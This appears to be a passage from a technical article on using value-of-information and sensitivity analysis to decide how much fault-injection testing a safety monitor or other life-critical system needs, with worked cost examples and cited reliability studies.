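Suppose a company is installing a machine with a monitor that shuts it down when a dangerous fault occurs. The chance of such a fault over the machine's life is 0.1. If the monitor misses the fault, the accident costs $10 million. A backup that eliminates the risk costs $40,000. The engineers think there is a 0.8 probability that the monitor's coverage is 0.99 and a 0.2 probability that it is 0.90.

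With a coverage of 0.99, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × $10 million = $10,000. With 0.90, it is $100,000. The average, weighted by the engineers' probabilities, is

0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $28,000.

This is less than the price of the backup, so a company that cares only about its average costs should do without one. The two options cost the same at 96% coverage.

### Varying one number at a time

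Analysts most often start by moving each input across its range while holding the others still. Suppose the other two inputs are also a little uncertain:

| Input | Range | Expected loss without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.99 to 0.90 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Chance of a fault | 0.08 to 0.12 | $22,400 to $33,600 |
| Cost of an accident | $8 million to $12 million | $22,400 to $33,600 |

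Varying one input at a time can't reveal combinations of inputs that change the decision. Coverage is the only input that moves the expected loss past $40,000 when varied alone. But if the chance of a fault and the cost of an accident are both at the top of their ranges, the expected loss is $40,320 and the backup becomes the better choice.

The result also depends on the values at which the analyst fixes the other inputs. With the coverage fixed at its most likely value of 0.99, the expected loss would appear to be $10,000 instead of $28,000. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) use a public health model to estimate that halving air pollution from transport would prevent 329 strokes a year if every input is fixed at its median, but 375 if the calculation averages over the inputs' uncertainty.

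### Importance measures from fault trees

Fault-tree analysts have their own measures of how much each event matters. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the accident if the event is certain, minus its probability if the event is impossible. In the example, an accident requires both a fault and a miss by the monitor, so each event's Birnbaum importance is the probability of the other. The probability of a fault is 0.1 and the average probability of a miss is 0.028, so the importance is 0.1 for the miss and 0.028 for the fault.

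Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the accident's probability that comes from combinations including a given event. It is 100% for both events here, because the accident happens only if both do. The common cause's 98% in the first section's two-channel shutdown system was also a Fussell–Vesely importance. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the accident becomes more likely if the event is certain to happen. It is 0.1/0.0028, or about 36, for the miss and 10 for the fault.

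Software can calculate these measures for thousands of events, and they help engineers see where extra protection would do the most good. The measures don't depend on how well anyone knows the probabilities. For example, the miss has a Birnbaum importance of 0.1 whether engineers estimated the coverage from 10,000 injected faults or guessed it.

A bad guess can make a number seem less important than it is. If the engineers had set β at 0.01% instead of 5% in the two-channel system, the common cause's share would have been 9%, and the number most in need of checking would have looked minor. Risk achievement worth is a useful second measure because it assumes that the event happens.

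### Shares of the variance

Variance-based sensitivity analysis does use the uncertainty in each input. The analyst runs the model many times with all the inputs varying together, then works out how much of the variance in the result comes from each one. If Y is the result and X an input, the first-order Sobol' index is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | X] is the average result for a given value of X. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned X exactly. A second index, the total effect, adds the variance that X causes in combination with other inputs. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) also defines both indices for failure, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

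If the chance of a fault and the cost of an accident are each equally likely to be at either end of their ranges, the first-order index is 88% for the coverage and 2% for each of the others. The remaining 7% comes from combinations, which the one-at-a-time table left out.

The index still doesn't account for the decision. If the backup cost $150,000, the company should never buy it, because the expected loss is $144,000 even with all three inputs at their worst values. Testing the coverage would then be pointless, but its index would still be 88%.

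Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025) show in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* that the first-order sensitivity index measures the relative value of learning an input if the loss grows with the square of the error. Few safety decisions have such a loss. In their example of choosing how strong to make a protective system, the indices were 30% for strength, 26% for load and 2% for cost of failure, while the relative values of learning these inputs were 47%, 39% and 6%. The order was the same, so the indices would have been enough to choose what to study first, but they can't show whether a study is worth its cost.

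### What perfect information is worth

The expected value of perfect information is the expected loss from the best decision today, minus the expected loss if the decision-maker could learn the truth first. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the chance of a fault and the cost of an accident as known again. If the company knew the coverage, it would buy the backup at 0.90 and do without it at 0.99. Its expected cost would be

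0.8 × $10,000 + 0.2 × $40,000 = $16,000.

Perfect information is therefore worth $28,000 − $16,000 = $12,000. All of this value comes from the one case in five where the company would change its mind and save $60,000. No test of the coverage can be worth more than $12,000, so the analyst can reject any test that costs more than that without further calculation. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses the same shortcut to decide when to stop a medical trial.

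If the other two inputs remain as uncertain as before, learning only the chance of a fault is worth nothing, because no value in its range would change the decision. The same is true of the cost of an accident. But learning both is worth $80, because there is a one-in-four chance that both are high, in which case the backup would save $320. The amount is small here, but the example shows that an analyst can't dismiss a group of inputs by dismissing each of them separately.

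The calculation should leave out things that nobody can learn in time. Knowing in advance whether an accident will happen would be worth almost $28,000 to the company, but no test can reveal that. Straub and colleagues make this distinction in an example with three protective systems, which cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. Knowing the highest load the system will ever face would be worth €1.88 million, while resolving everything that research could resolve would be worth €0.92 million.

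On current knowledge, the €15 million system is the best choice in the example. But the most valuable single number to learn is the strength of the €13 million system. Learning it is worth €459,000, because a good result would let the owner switch to that system and save €2 million. An analyst who studied only the preferred design would have given this number no importance.

### What 100 injected faults are worth

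Real tests leave some doubt, so the expected value of sample information measures the average saving from seeing a particular test's result before deciding. For example, the engineers could inject 100 faults and count how many the monitor misses. They would expect about one miss if the coverage is 0.99 and about ten if it is 0.90.

The engineers use Bayes' rule to update their probability q that the coverage is 0.90. The expected loss without a backup is $10,000 + $90,000 × q, so the company should buy the backup if q is above one third. Four misses leave q at 0.21, close to its initial value, while five raise it to 0.75. The company should therefore buy the backup if there are five or more misses.

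This rule can fail in two ways. A monitor with 0.99 coverage has five or more misses 0.34% of the time, and the company then spends $30,000 more than it needed to. A monitor with 0.90 coverage has four or fewer misses 2.4% of the time, and the expected cost is then $60,000 higher than with the backup. The value of the test is

$12,000 − 0.8 × 0.0034 × $30,000 − 0.2 × 0.0237 × $60,000 ≈ $11,600.

| Injected faults | Misses needed to buy the backup | Value of the test |
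|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | $5,500 |
| 50 | 3 | $10,300 |
| 100 | 5 | $11,600 |
| 200 | 9 | $11,980 |

Ten injections provide almost half of the possible value. If each costs $20, going from 50 to 100 adds about $1,300 of value for $1,000, while going from 100 to 200 adds less than $400 for $2,000. The company should therefore stop at around 100. The coverage would still be quite uncertain by the standards of the fault-injection studies, but the company only needs to know whether it is above or below 96%.

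### Uncertain numbers that aren't worth studying

The number with the widest range may be a poor choice for a test. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, use the example of a regulator deciding whether to ban dichloromethane, a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee. The cancer risk is the product of how much coffee people drink, how much solvent it contains and how strongly the solvent causes cancer. The values below are reductions in a typical drinker's lifetime risk:

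| Factor | Value of knowing it exactly | Value of a feasible study |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the solvent's effect | 6.4 per million | 0.0065 per million |
| Amount of solvent in the coffee | 1.6 per million | 0.64 per million |
| Amount of coffee people drink | 0.16 per million | 0.10 per million |

The strength of the solvent's effect is by far the most uncertain factor and the most valuable to know, but it is the least worth studying. This ranking depends on the extreme assumption that a study of it would typically be wrong by a factor of ten billion. A better study could be worth much more. The example still shows why an analyst should compare the tests that people can carry out.

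Further testing can still be worthwhile after a perfect test record. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) considers an image classifier used to find defects in X-rays of welds. The company can rely on the classifier alone, pay an inspector £350 per image to check every image, or send the inspector only the images in which the classifier finds a serious defect.

In a test on 246 images, the classifier correctly identified all 60 welds with a defect called lack of penetration. More testing was still worth the most for this defect, up to £5,107 per 100 images, because 60 correct results are consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%, and a missed defect can cost tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. The classifier made some errors on sound welds, but more testing on these was worth nothing because it wouldn't have changed the best way to inspect them.

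The £5,107 applies to a project in which every weld has that defect, and nobody would know that before the inspection. In a real project, the company would have to choose one method for a mixture of sound and defective welds, and the value of testing would depend on the mixture.

### Fixed and running costs

Once a simulator exists, injecting another fault may take almost no extra work. Engineers do most of the work earlier, when they build the simulator, write the workload, decide what counts as a failure and compare the simulator with real hardware.

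Suppose this work costs $50,000. It isn't worth doing for the single machine in the example, since even perfect information is worth only $12,000. If the company has five different monitors with the same costs and uncertainties, and can test all of them on the same simulator, the tests are worth about $58,000 in total, which is more than the work costs.

The case for testing is much stronger if many machines use the same monitor. Jackson and his co-authors advise analysts to multiply the value for one person by the number of people the decision will affect, and the same applies to machines. If the company is about to install 1,000 machines with identical monitors, one test of 100 injections informs all 1,000 purchases and is worth about $11.6 million. An operator with one unusual machine may reasonably accept a judged coverage value, even though the manufacturer should have tested it.

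Engineers should include validation in the budget, even if it makes a test look less affordable. Without validation, they don't know how closely the simulated coverage matches the real coverage, and the value of $11,600 assumes a perfect match. The result must also arrive before the company has to decide, unlike the results of the Explorer's missions.

### Failure rates too small to test

The 100 injections are enough because the company only needs to distinguish between two possible coverages that are far apart. If an accident cost $4 billion instead of $10 million, the backup would be worth buying unless the coverage was above 0.9999. Showing that it is, with 95% confidence, would take about 30,000 injections without a miss, by the zero-failure bound.

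A fast simulator could run 30,000 injections in a few hours, but the monitor would probably fail the test unless it was much better than required. Its chance of catching all of them is 5% if its coverage is exactly 0.9999, and 74% if its coverage is 0.99999.

Aircraft computers have to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

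Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also reject two ways around this. The first is to keep fixing bugs and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers can make the same mistakes, just as one technician can miscalibrate both sensors. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Tests can expose a dependence that strong, but not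 one that causes rare but still dangerous joint failures. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, which is far too often for an aircraft, engineers could test them for 100 years and most likely never see it happen.

Littlewood and Strigini, who reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, largely agree in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011). But they deny that there is a fixed limit to what tests can show. Faster computers have made very long tests feasible on emulators. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment works properly and can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the checking program misses every failure of a certain kind, a billion clean runs can't remove that doubt.

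### Splitting the system into parts

Butler and Finelli write that the "only hope" is to calculate the system's failure probability from quantities engineers can measure with moderate testing. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that designers should make this possible from the start by keeping the number of interacting components small.

White, in *Designing Fault-Injection Experiments for the Reliability of Embedded Systems*, shows how this could work for hardware. He considers a hypothetical flight-control system with seven computers connected by 42 links. Field records provide the parts' failure rates, and an analysis of the design shows that the system can tolerate any two faults. Fault injection then measures how long the system takes to recover and how often it mishandles a third fault.

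According to the model, the system reaches one such three-fault state on about 1.4 in 10 million flights. If the system mishandles the third fault less than once in 1,000 times, this state adds at most 1.4 in 10 billion to the failure probability. An injection test can easily establish the one-in-1,000 limit, but nobody could observe the final probability directly.

White calculates that 257,442 successful injections would be enough to show that the whole system meets the one-in-a-billion target, with only a one-in-a-billion chance that the result is misleading. At ten seconds each, the injections would take about a month. Testing the assembled system to the same standard would require 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for 21,000 years.

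The saving comes from the assumptions that connect the parts. White assumes that components fail at constant rates and that the design analysis is right about the first two faults. His method covers only hardware, so it leaves out a bug that could stop all seven computers if they run the same program. It therefore answers Butler and Finelli's objection for random hardware faults but not for software.

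### Simulating rare events

Engineers can also use importance sampling to simulate rare failures. They draw the inputs from a distribution that produces more failures, then give each failure a smaller weight to correct for the change.

If a system fails when the noise in a sensor exceeds five standard deviations, and the noise follows a normal curve, the probability of failure is about one in 3.5 million. To estimate it with a typical error of 10%, an ordinary simulation needs about 350 million runs. If the engineers move the centre of the curve to five standard deviations, half of the runs fail. To correct for the shift, they multiply each failure by the ratio of its probability under the original curve to its probability under the shifted one. About 570 runs then give the same precision.

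Another method, called splitting, divides the path to failure into stages. Suppose one in ten simulated flights brings two aircraft within a certain distance. The computer makes many copies of those flights and continues them with new random events, and one in ten of the copies brings the aircraft even closer. If the same fraction passes each stage, the estimated probability after six stages is one in a million, and the estimate takes thousands of runs instead of hundreds of millions. The method works badly if the engineers choose the wrong stages. For example, aircraft that collide after a sudden turn may never have passed through the earlier stages.

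Both methods save computing time, but they can't show that the model is right about extreme conditions. If the standard deviation of the sensor noise is really 10% larger than the engineers assumed, the true failure probability is nearly ten times what the 570 runs will estimate, however precise that estimate is. Ordinary measurements may support the normal curve near its centre but provide little evidence about noise five standard deviations out. Butler and Finelli make the same point about software models, which may be accurate for moderate failure rates but wrong for tiny ones.

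### When the calculation uses judged inputs

One objection is that the value of a test depends on the same kind of judgement the test is supposed to check, so the most overconfident engineers would see the least reason to test. The engineers' 0.2 probability of low coverage is itself a guess. If they had said 0.05, perfect information would have been worth only $3,000, and if they had been certain of 0.99 coverage, it would have been worth nothing.

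Hammitt and Shlyakhter compared the errors in 382 forecasts of US energy demand in 1990 with the forecasters' stated ranges. An analyst who trusted the ranges and assumed normal errors would have underestimated the value of perfect information by a factor of 668. Leaving out the 67 worst forecasts reduced the factor to about 15. Both factors depend on treating the stated ranges as 68% intervals and on a loss that grows with the square of the error, which gives large errors great weight.

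Overconfidence doesn't always make a test look less valuable. If the engineers had put the probability of low coverage at 0.9, perfect information would also have been worth $3,000, because the company would already be planning to buy the backup. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a similar counterexample, in which greater uncertainty makes the cautious option so clearly best that more information is less likely to change the decision.

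The judged inputs only have to be accurate enough, though, to show whether the test is worth more than it costs. If the 100 injections cost $2,000 in total, they are worth doing for any probability of low coverage between 4% and 92%, so engineers who disagree strongly about the monitor can still agree to test it. If they cost $11,000, the range narrows to 19–61%, and the engineers' estimate of 20% is barely inside it. An analyst can calculate these limits before asking anyone for a more exact probability.

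How well the test exposes a weakness is also a judgement. Suppose the coverage is 0.90, but there is an even chance that the workload hides the weakness and the monitor appears to have a coverage of 0.99. The value of the 100 injections then falls from $11,600 to about $5,800, and more injections with the same workload cannot raise it above $6,000. The company would do better to spend the money on a second workload than on more injections.

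None of these calculations can put a value on finding something the model leaves out, such as the flaws the scanner missed in the MulVAL test.
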